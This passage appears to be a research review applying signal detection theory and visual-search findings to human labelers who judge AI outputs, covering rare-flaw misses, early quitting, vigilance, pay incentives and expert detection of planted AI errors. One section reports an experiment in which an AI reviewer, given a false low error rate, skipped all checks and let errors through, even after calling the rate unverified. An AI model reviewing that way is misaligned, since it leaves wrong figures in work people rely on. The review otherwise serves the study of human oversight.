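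Experts show the same pattern. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Over many months, the researchers also added the same 100 cases to a hospital's normal screening work, where only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. In the hospital, the radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers, more than twice the rate when half the cases had cancer, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of all misses in breast screening. One comparison is limited evidence for that estimate, because hospital work differs from a test in other ways. For example, a false alarm in the hospital sends a real woman for further examination, which is a reason to flag fewer cases whatever the base rate.

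Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. In a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a labeler who flags one output in five might easily miss an invented legal citation if that kind of flaw appears in one output in a thousand.

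### How large and how general the shift is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared 1–30% of the time, most often 2–5%, with one in which they appeared 40–60% of the time. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

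| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The effect size for the criterion c was g = −1.80. This is the medium-prevalence score minus the low-prevalence score, measured in standard deviations, so the negative value means that people were more reluctant to report rare targets. If people's criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, c itself would have changed by about 0.54, not 1.80. Sensitivity showed no reliable change.

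The shift was about 0.05 larger for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, or between searches with and without time limits. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but the studies of radiologists and airport screeners make it hard to argue that expertise protects people.

The average shift of −1.80 is probably too large. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments explain the pattern better. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since even the range predicted for a new study lies entirely below zero.

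### Giving up the search

So far the labeler has had only one threshold, the criterion, which is the evidence a person needs before calling an item a target. Someone searching a crowded picture also has a quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before answering that no target is there. In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that rarity changes both thresholds. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence about each item and inspect fewer items.

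Eye tracking makes the early quitting visible. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, had students look for a letter T among 24 items, the rest of which were misshapen Ls. When the students could search for as long as they liked, they behaved as follows:

| Displays with a T | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Items inspected | Time before a correct "absent" |
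|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 1% | 7.3 | 5.4 seconds |
| 50% | 67% | 10% | 9.6 | 7.0 seconds |
| 90% | 82% | 28% | 12.9 | 8.7 seconds |

The usual formula converts these averages to criteria of roughly 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. But a good part of the apparent reluctance to flag at 10% must come from items the students never looked at. A single criterion value doesn't distinguish between seeing a flaw without flagging it and never reaching it.

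This matters when a labeler reads a long answer or a large code change. Suppose a labeler reads 60% of each code change and catches 84% of the bugs in that part. Their overall hit rate is about 50%, the same as that of labeler B, who read everything but wanted strong evidence before flagging. If both were told to flag more doubtful cases, B would catch more flaws, but this labeler would mostly add false alarms in the part they already read, and the other 40% would stay unread.

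Stopping early can be sensible. If the base rate is p, and a labeler has read a fraction f of an output without finding anything, the chance that a flaw remains in the rest is

p(1 − f)/(1 − pf)

When a labeler has read half of a code change and found no bug, the chance that the second half contains one is 33% if half of all changes have a bug, 5% if a tenth do, and 0.5% if one in a hundred does. These figures assume that a change has at most one bug, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the labeler would notice it on reaching it. The second half takes just as long to read in each case, so a labeler who wants to find as many bugs as possible per hour has good reason to read less of each change as the model improves, although the developer may want every change read to the end.

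Peltier and Becker found that people who give up a search sometimes guess, whereas Wolfe and Van Wert had assumed that they always answer "absent". In some trials the computer removed the display after five fixations (pauses of the eye), when the students had inspected only about three items. On displays without the target, a T, the students still reported one 6% of the time when targets were rare, 34% when half the displays had one and 68% when most did. A labeler who runs out of time may also guess about the unread part of an answer, passing it if the model has a good reputation and distrusting it if the model has a bad one.

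Under the two-threshold account, skipping part of every display should lower measured sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop. People may also guess "present" less often when targets are rare, which would remove false alarms and could hide the loss of sensitivity. The eye-tracking data are more direct evidence of early quitting than any calculation of d′.

People who answer "absent" hundreds of times may also press the button out of habit, even when they have seen the target. Letting them correct their last answer removed the low-prevalence effect in one early study, but later experiments did not replicate this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked how often people's attention drifted during searches with 10% or 50% prevalence. They attribute most misses of rare targets to this drifting. If they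 are right, some labelers miss flaws because their attention drifts while they look over the answer.

Radiologists miss problems in an image in three ways, which Wolfe says have traditionally seemed about equally common. They never look at the spot, they look too briefly to recognize the problem, or they look at length and decide it is harmless. There are hints that the first failure accounts for a larger share of misses when radiologists scroll through hundreds of slices of a scan. Wolfe suggests they may overestimate how much of the scan they have covered. A reviewer scrolling through forty changed files could easily make the same mistake.

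Finding one problem can also make people less likely to report another in the same image. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search" because they thought searchers stop looking once they have found something. Early stopping explains only some of these cases. Sometimes the first find draws attention to similar things, so a labeler who has caught one wrong date might keep checking dates and miss a faulty inference.

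Without feedback, people know how long they took to find the targets they found but nothing about the ones they missed, so they have little way to tell when they are stopping too soon. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) secretly inserted the target near where a person was looking, at a time they chose. They found that the time people took to find targets affected when they gave up on displays without one. Labelers who mostly find flaws in the opening paragraph could therefore learn to stop reading early, and would then miss the later flaws that might have taught them to keep reading.

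People differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. In one earlier experiment with 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students searches at 10% and 50% prevalence, along with tests of memory, attention and personality. Students who did better with rare targets tended to take longer before answering "absent" (correlation 0.79), and those who scored well at one prevalence level tended to score well at the other (correlation 0.67). A gold set in which half the items are flawed may therefore show roughly which labelers will do best when flaws are rare, even though it overestimates the share of flaws they will catch.

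### When rarity widens the category

Some experiments have found the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, in colors between blue and purple, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. The equivalent for a labeler would be a criterion that falls as flaws become rarer, so that outputs that once seemed acceptable start to look bad.

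In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced much of the conflict to feedback. Their participants judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200, with no announcement. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy, gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the category when they later worked without it.

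Lyu and colleagues explain the two shifts by what people can observe about their own work. Labeler A, with a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16, shows how this works over 1,000 outputs:

| Base rate | Outputs flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 228 | 16 | 144 |

Without feedback, A sees only the first column of results. The number of flags has more than halved, and A can't tell whether the outputs have improved or A has become careless. A labeler who suspects carelessness will start to flag milder cases. To get back to 500 flags, A would have to lower the criterion from 0 to about −0.9 and flag 45% of sound outputs. With feedback, A learns that nine out of ten errors are now false alarms, and the natural response is to flag less.

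In most experiments with other materials, feedback also makes people more reluctant to report rare things, but the category widens less consistently without feedback. In a large online study of skin lesions, Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the usual low-prevalence effect with feedback and only a weak, statistically insignificant reversal without it. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint matching in which rarity had no effect without feedback, and experiments on labeling blood cells gave a similar result. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, also found that explicit feedback shifted the criterion when matches and mismatches were unequally common.

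In visual search, people seem to become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, even without feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased this shift by 0.97. Since the average over all the studies was −1.80, the studies without feedback must have averaged between about −0.8 and −1.8. Feedback given only at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication.

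The kind of task probably explains part of this. People looking for a T know what counts as a T, so their definition is unlikely to shift, but they may stop searching a large display too early. Judging the color of a single dot requires no search, but people can change their minds about which shades count as blue.

Labelers do both kinds of work and seldom learn whether they were right. Judging short replies for rudeness or misleading emphasis is closer to judging dots, so as the model improves, labelers may start to flag replies they would once have passed. Labelers who look for a wrong figure in a long report, or a bug in a large code change, are more like the people looking for a T, and will probably stop searching sooner and miss more flaws.

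These two tendencies would distort a developer's picture of progress in opposite directions. Suppose a new model has a tenth as many flawed outputs as the old one, and labelers have a d′ of 2 throughout. The new criteria below are invented for illustration:

| | Flawed outputs in 1,000 | Outputs flagged | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, c = 0 | 200 | 295 | 168 |
| New model, c stays at 0 | 20 | 172 | 17 |
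| New model, c rises to 1 | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| New model, c falls to −0.5 | 20 | 321 | 19 |

If labelers become more reluctant to flag outputs, flags drop by about 90%, which matches the true improvement, but they miss half of the remaining flaws. If they instead widen what they count as a flaw, they flag slightly more outputs than before, and the developer may conclude that the new model is no better. Even if their criterion stays fixed, the improvement will look much smaller than it is, because most of their flags on the new model's outputs are false alarms. The developer needs gold items to distinguish these cases.

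Many labelers may start with practice items and feedback, then work without feedback. In the skin-lesion study, a block of rare targets with feedback made people more reluctant to report targets in the next block. If few practice items contain flaws, labelers might likewise become reluctant to report flaws and stay that way after the feedback stops.

### Over a long session

Detection can also decline over time while the base rate stays the same, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock-like device for occasional double steps of its hand, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

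Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections during a watch, comes from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the dispute in *The vigilance decrement*. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became stricter about reporting signals but stayed equally sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

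Many of those losses in sensitivity may be artifacts of measurement. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but vigilance tasks produce so few false alarms that their rate can barely fall. The drop in hits then looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a labeler has a true d′ of 3 and a criterion that rises from 1 in the morning to 1.5 in the afternoon. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%. The labeler sees 100 sound gold items in each session and flags none of them, as is likely with such strict criteria. The log-linear correction turns both zeros into a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The estimated d′ therefore falls from about 3.1 to 2.6, although sensitivity has not changed, and the estimated criterion rises by only half as much as the true one.

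Thomson and colleagues tested this argument in 2016 by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. For one group they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they counted every response. When they counted only responses to four-legged animals and lures, people had become stricter about responding but no less sensitive. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree that ruling out all loss of sensitivity goes too far.

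Lapses of attention are another explanation, and they distort the usual measures. If labeler A passes a fifth of all outputs without reading them, the hit rate falls from 84% to 67% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 13%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.35, so A appears less able to detect flaws and more reluctant to report them, even though A's performance on the outputs A reads has not changed. When researchers reanalyzed one large study with a model that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the loss of sensitivity that the earlier analysis had suggested.

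A stricter criterion over time may also reflect learning. People often begin a watch by reporting more signals than there are, then adjust their reports to match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies in which this adjustment accounted for much of the change in criterion. Labelers who switch to a better model might at first expect the old error rate, then gradually flag fewer flaws.

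These findings may not fully apply to labeling, because Mackworth's signals vanished quickly and an AI's answer stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. That is reassuring for labelers who can reread a doubtful sentence, but less so for those who must judge short posts quickly while remembering a long rulebook, because their conditions resemble those Parasuraman identified. Labelers who set their own pace can also hurry as the day goes on, and then the quitting threshold matters more than fading attention.

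### From images to AI outputs

The low-prevalence effect probably runs in the same direction for text and code. It has appeared with letters, luggage, mammograms, faces, fingerprints and road hazards, and in people who do such work for a living. The experiments on widening categories are even closer to judging AI outputs, since in one of them people assessed the content of proposals for scientific experiments.

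The size of the effect is harder to generalize to people reviewing AI outputs. A display of 24 letters takes seconds to search, and the searcher knows exactly what the target looks like. A reviewer may spend an hour on a code change and has to recognize kinds of bugs they have never seen. People also read text in order, so quitting early would leave the end of an answer unchecked, whereas someone searching a picture can check the most suspicious items first. And a reviewer who must understand a program to approve it might read to the end even when bugs are rare.

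Search experiments also keep the target equally hard to see as it becomes rarer. As models improve, their flaws are likely to become both rarer and subtler, because the obvious flaws often disappear first. Subtler flaws raise c even if the labeler's threshold stays fixed, as with the labeler who was better at spotting factual errors than faulty reasoning. This rise can be mistaken for a growing reluctance to report flaws. To separate the effect of rarity from that of subtlety, a developer would have to put the same seeded flaws into both a mostly sound batch and a mostly flawed one.

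## How do payoffs and instructions move the criterion?

A developer who wants labelers to catch more flaws can reward them for each flaw they find, penalize misses, or tell them that misses are serious. According to signal detection theory, all of these should move the criterion without changing sensitivity. The classic experiments largely supported this. In their 1966 book, Green and Swets described listeners who tried to detect a tone in noise while the experimenters varied how often the tone came, or how much the listeners won or lost for each kind of answer. Both changes moved the listeners along a single ROC curve. Later experiments have shown that people usually move their criterion in the right direction but stop short of the best one.

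### Base rates and payoffs compared

Base rates and payoffs enter the best-criterion formula in the same way. If one answer is three times as likely to be right, or pays three times as much when it is right, the best criterion lies (ln 3)/d′ from the midpoint. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out that the effects add when both apply.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, compared the two directly. They showed 319 people a pair of squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. Sometimes a message stated that one side was three times more likely to be right. In other blocks, a correct answer on one side earned three points and a correct answer on the other earned one. The message came either before or after the squares. The table gives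 the size of the shift for messages that favored either side:

| Message | Median criterion | Best criterion | Share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds, before the squares | 0.55–0.58 | 0.76–0.79 | 70–76% |
| Odds, after the squares | 0.67–0.75 | 0.91–0.95 | 74–79% |
| Rewards, before the squares | 0.19–0.23 | 0.67–0.69 | 28–34% |
| Rewards, after the squares | 0.23–0.30 | 0.73–0.74 | 31–41% |

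People moved their criterion about three quarters of the optimal distance in response to stated odds, but only about a third in response to rewards. However, the favored side was right 66% of the time, not the stated 75%, which makes the optimal shift for odds about 40% smaller. People therefore moved somewhat too far for the true odds. They got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to notice the discrepancy.

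Measured sensitivity also fell when a message favored one side, and it fell more when the message was about odds than when it was about rewards. A likely reason is that people don't put an off-center criterion in the same place each time. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true d′ of 2 will be measured as 1.8. This drop doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence*, cues about probability moved c from 0.70 to −0.03 and had no effect on d′.

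### Why people stop short

One reason may be that a misplaced criterion often lowers the expected payoff only slightly. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) showed that the expected payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. With the three-to-one rewards and a d′ of 1.57, the best criterion earns 1.66 points per trial. Someone who moves a third of the way there earns 1.62, and someone who ignores the rewards earns 1.57. But the payoff is just as flat for three-to-one odds, so the flatness can't explain why people respond more to odds than to rewards.

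Bohil and Maddox (2003), in *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects*, point to a difference between unequal base rates and unequal payoffs. The criterion that earns the most also gives the most correct answers when base rates are unequal, but not when payoffs are. In the same example, moving to the criterion that earns the most lowers accuracy from 78% to 73%. People who dislike being wrong may settle on a criterion between the most rewarding and the most accurate, and labelers who see accuracy as their job might do the same.

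People also find it hard to disregard weak evidence. When sensitivity is close to zero, the best policy is to give the safer answer every time. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* tested people who had little or no memory to go on, in a task where one kind of error had serious consequences. They still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after every trial, and did about as badly when the error cost them their own money. In a third experiment the researchers removed the study phase, so there was nothing to remember, and most people still relied partly on information they knew was worthless. A labeler who can't follow a mathematical proof might likewise pass it because it looks tidy, even when missing a flaw is so serious that it would be better to flag every such proof.

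### Rewards, feedback and cameras

In search experiments, researchers have tried to offset the low-prevalence effect with payoffs. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), 36 people memorized three household objects and decided whether any of them appeared in a ring of eight. Half the displays contained one of the three. The target was the common object in 70% of those displays, the second most common in 20% and the rare one in 10%. For a correct answer within a second, people earned 7 points for the rare object, 2 for the second and 1 for the common one, and they got a lottery ticket for each point. Another 36 people earned 2 points for any correct answer.

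Both groups missed the rare object most often, but the difference between rare and common objects was smaller with unequal rewards. Since 7 points at 10% are worth as much as 1 point at 70%, people guided by expected value should have shown no difference. Hadjipanayi and colleagues report misses and response times, not c or d′, so the rewards could have changed either. Their comparison of the two groups was also exploratory. They describe an earlier single-target experiment in which payoffs restored detection of rare targets when people lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm and gained more for a hit than for a correct rejection.

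Motivation can have similar effects without money. The experiments in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* used displays of which 4% contained a target, with 20 untrained people in each group. In the false-feedback experiments, participants read after each block that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real performance. The table compares each treated group with its control group, and a dash means no statistically significant difference:

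| Treatment | Search | Misses | False alarms | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback about misses | Mammograms | Fewer | More | Lower | – |
| False feedback about misses and false alarms | Mammograms | – | More | Lower | – |
| A signed pledge to do their best | Letters | Fewer | – | – | Higher |
| The same pledge | Mammograms | – | – | – | – |
| An emotive text about the task's medical importance | Mammograms | Fewer | – | Lower | – |

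People who read that they were better than average said they felt more motivated, but they performed no differently from the control group. Criticism did change performance, mostly by making people readier to say "cancer". Even those who read that they were raising too many false alarms went on to raise more of them, perhaps because missing a cancer seemed worse. The groups with a lower criterion also took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear, so they may have searched more thoroughly. With only 20 cancers per person, a modest gain in sensitivity could easily have gone undetected.

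Being watched has a much smaller effect. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015), 100 students looked for a tool among other objects, once alone and once in front of two cameras. They believed a stranger would analyze the video.

| Displays with a tool | Misses, filmed | Misses, alone | c, filmed | c, alone | d′, filmed | d′, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
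| 2% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 1.19 | 1.24 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| 10% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 3.49 | 3.40 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.71 | 3.63 |

Miyazaki attributes the improvement to a shift in the criterion, because the change in c was statistically significant (p = .035) and the change in d′ was not (p = .068). This difference in p-values is weak evidence for a criterion shift over a change in sensitivity. Misses fell while false alarms stayed about the same. By the formulas, such a change raises d′ by twice as much as it lowers c, and the table shows roughly that pattern. Either way, the cameras changed c by only about 0.05, whereas going from 50% to 2% prevalence changed it by about 1.

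### Instructions and experience

A developer might tell labelers that a new model makes fewer errors. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) tested how people respond to such news. Forty-eight students played firefighters in a smoke-filled virtual building that held 25 gas cylinders. The cylinders of middle width were explosive, and the students had to remove them before rescuing someone. Half the students trained with about two explosive cylinders per trial and half with about six. Before the test, an experimenter told them truthfully that there would now be far fewer, far more or a similar number.

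When the test had about two explosive cylinders, students who had trained with six removed more harmless ones than students who had trained with two, although they knew the number had dropped. When the test had about six, training made no difference to how many harmless ones students removed. All groups missed few explosive cylinders. Tai and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c from this task, but they take the extra removals as a sign that the students kept a criterion suited to their training. Each group had only 12 people. Some excess caution was also sensible, because removing a harmless cylinder wasted a little time, whereas leaving an explosive one could end the mission.

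The people who judged dots responded strongly to stated odds, but they had no earlier experience that contradicted those odds. According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people often underuse base rates they read in a summary and are more sensitive to those they experience directly. Telling labelers that a new model is better may therefore have little effect until they have worked with it for a while.

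Small differences in wording can matter even when people get no feedback. Tai and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people read that each display held "0, 1, or 2 targets" and others read "1 or 2 targets". Mentioning zero shortened searches and reduced both hits and false alarms. Labelers who read that an answer "may contain errors" could stop searching sooner than those who read that it contains at least one.

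### Pay and guidelines as a payoff matrix

A labeler's pay puts a price on each of the four outcomes, whether or not anyone planned it. Suppose a company pays a fixed amount per output and deducts a dollar for each error it finds. A second person reviews every flag, but only one pass in ten. A false alarm then costs the labeler a dollar, and a miss costs 10 cents on average. With a base rate of 10%,

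β* = (0.90/0.10) × (1.00/0.10) = 90

and for a labeler with a d′ of 2, c* = ln 90/2, or 2.25. This labeler would earn the most by missing 89% of flaws. The deduction is the same for both kinds of error, but the pattern of reviews makes a false alarm ten times as expensive as a miss.

Guidelines set a price too, and it depends on how sure labelers think they must be before they flag. With the same base rate and sensitivity, different rules imply very different criteria:

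| Rule | β* | c* | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flag anything that might be wrong", read as a 10% chance of a flaw | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| A dollar off for every error, when the company finds them all | 9 | 1.10 | 54% |
| "Flag only clear errors", read as 70% sure | 21 | 1.52 | 70% |
| A dollar off for every error found, with one pass in ten reviewed | 90 | 2.25 | 89% |
| "Flag only clear errors", read as 95% sure | 171 | 2.57 | 94% |

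Two labelers who read "clear" differently could thus catch 30% and 6% of the same flaws while both follow the instruction.

The fixed payment doesn't affect the criterion, because the labeler earns it with either answer. But it rewards speed, which gives labelers a reason to stop reading early. Many tasks also require a written explanation for each flag. If the explanation takes 30 cents' worth of time and flagging a real flaw avoids an expected loss of only 10 cents, no amount of evidence makes the flag worthwhile. If a disputed flag can get work rejected, and rejections count against a labeler's record and limit access to later jobs, one such flag may cost far more than the price of the item.

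Penalizing labelers for disagreeing with each other can lead them to flag nothing. Suppose a labeler loses money whenever a second labeler gives a different answer. If the second labeler catches 84% of flaws and flags 16% of sound outputs, the first earns the most with a criterion of 1.1, which also maximizes accuracy but catches only 46% of flaws. Once everyone adopts that criterion, other labelers will pass a typical flawed output more often than they flag it. For every output, passing is then more likely than flagging to match another labeler's answer, so labelers earn the most by flagging nothing. This assumes that labelers make their errors independently. In practice they tend to catch the same glaring flaws, so flagging those would still pay, and the penalty would mainly discourage people from reporting subtle ones.

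Labelers probably respond less to payoffs than these calculations suggest. In the earlier example, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. If labelers made three quarters of the best adjustment for the base rate and a third of the best one for payoffs, as the people judging dots roughly did, their criterion would be about 0.46. They would miss 29% of flaws instead of 16%, but total harm would rise by only about 15%.

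Those proportions come from brief judgments about dots, and none of the experiments described here varied labelers' pay or guidelines. A developer could measure the effect by randomly splitting its labelers in half, giving each half a different version of a guideline, and including the same gold items in both halves' work. Confidence ratings would help distinguish a stricter criterion from a real gain in sensitivity. The developer would also need to check that the new wording hadn't changed what labelers count as a flaw.

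### An AI reviewer with a stated error rate

Payoffs also affect how much of an output is worth checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found a flaw decays exponentially with time. If a share q of drafts contain a flaw, the checking time that minimizes the total cost is

V = κ ln(q/q₀)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. Below the error rate q₀, checking costs more than it saves. This break-even rate equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of an escaped flaw and the cost of repairing one. If finding a flaw takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and an escaped flaw costs 600, then q₀ is about 0.85%. A checker should spend 11.5 minutes on each draft when 8.5% are flawed and 23 minutes when 85% are. In both cases, flaws will remain in 0.85% of all drafts, so a better model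 saves the checker time without reducing the number of flaws that escape.

Lijo used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people to test whether checking rises with the error rate in this way. The model reviewed briefs that each contained nine financial figures, at most one of them wrong, and could look up the source of each figure. Lijo told the model how often the briefs contained an error, that a lookup took 3 minutes, and that a missed error would lose 10 hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

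On average, the model checked more as the stated error rate rose. The formula prescribes a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the model made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked everything in 54% of them, and from 10% upward it always checked everything. A single lookup caught about a third of the errors, so a partial check would have had some value. But Lijo estimates that, compared with the better of checking everything and checking nothing, one lookup would have saved less than a minute per draft at 2% and about four minutes at 5%.

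Stating a false error rate did much more damage. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the prompt stated 3%, the model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. With the true rate in the prompt, no wrong figures remained. An added instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 such reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. The false rate therefore changed how much the model checked, which corresponds to the quitting threshold in human search, but had no visible effect on how it judged what it saw.

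The test is not direct evidence about human labelers. They rarely have an exact value for each minute and each error, and the firefighting experiment suggests that their past experience can outweigh the rate they are told.

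## How well do people spot flaws in AI outputs?

People who check AI outputs often miss half or more of the flaws. Many of the studies that show this don't report a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether the cause is poor sensitivity or a strict criterion.

### Planted errors in an AI's ratings

One experiment provides both hit and false-alarm rates. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts, all with a degree and some teaching experience, first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

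If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a criterion of 0.72, so the experts had limited sensitivity and were reluctant to flag. The area under the ROC curve, which uses the whole agreement scale, was 0.77. This converts to a d′ of about 1.05 (95% interval roughly 0.9 to 1.2).

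Larger errors were easier to catch. The study gives one false-alarm rate for all sizes, so the table uses 10% throughout:

| Size of the planted error | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 0.58 |

As with the labeler who was better at spotting factual errors than faulty reasoning, c changes here although the threshold doesn't.

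The criterion of 0.72 also depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff. The experts gave agreement ratings, which the researchers converted to flags, and counting a neutral 3 as a flag would have lowered the criterion. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were planted errors. At that rate and a d′ of 1.13, a criterion of about 1.0 gives the most correct judgments, so the experts flagged somewhat more readily than was best for accuracy. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, however, the best criterion is close to 0.

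Real errors would probably be harder to detect. The experts had already scored each video, so they could compare their own score with the AI's. The researchers also left out six unaltered scores that were off by more than a point. They kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, which excluded errors that take outside knowledge to spot. One video made an error of that kind by placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Urging these experts to flag errors more readily would have done little good.

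After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised only 21% of their own where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong, Lin and Lee conclude that experts often recognize a faulty output without changing their rating. An expert who spots a false AI score has good reason to keep their own, so this needn't be a failure. When the experts did revise their scores on planted errors, they moved toward the false score only 17% of the time, or in about 11 of 312 judgments. But a developer who recorded only the revisions would learn very little about which AI scores the experts distrusted.

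### Accepting and rejecting AI advice

Deciding whether to take an AI's advice is also a detection task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it this way in ten existing datasets, with about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For example, dermatologists judged skin lesions, and online participants judged whether videos were deepfakes. The analysis covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. In these cases, people accepted the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

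Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as a hit, but when the signal is a flaw, a hit is rejecting wrong advice. People rejected 80% of the wrong advice (hits) and 66% of the right advice (false alarms), which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a criterion of −0.63. The low d′ means they could barely tell right advice from wrong, and the negative criterion means they leaned toward rejecting advice.

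They therefore look eager to flag, whereas the experts who rated videos were reluctant. Much of the contrast comes from leaving out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed. On average the AI was right 77% of the time. People's first answers differed from right advice in 21% of all cases and from wrong advice in 13%. In roughly another 10%, the person had made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to object. Those cases are misses too, and including them changes the result:

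| Cases counted | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements only | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| All cases | 45% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| All cases, if people had kept their first answers | 57% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.22 |

The last two rows are rough because they combine averages from very different datasets. They also rely on Berger and colleagues' assumption that people never reject advice that matches their first answer. Across all cases, people were moderately reluctant to reject advice, much like the experts who rated videos. Seeing the advice made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers and left their sensitivity about the same.

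People in these datasets would have done better to accept more of the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, always accepting its answer would have made them right about 62% of the time, whereas their actual choices were right about 52% of the time. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, but a dermatologist might reasonably consider some errors worse than others.

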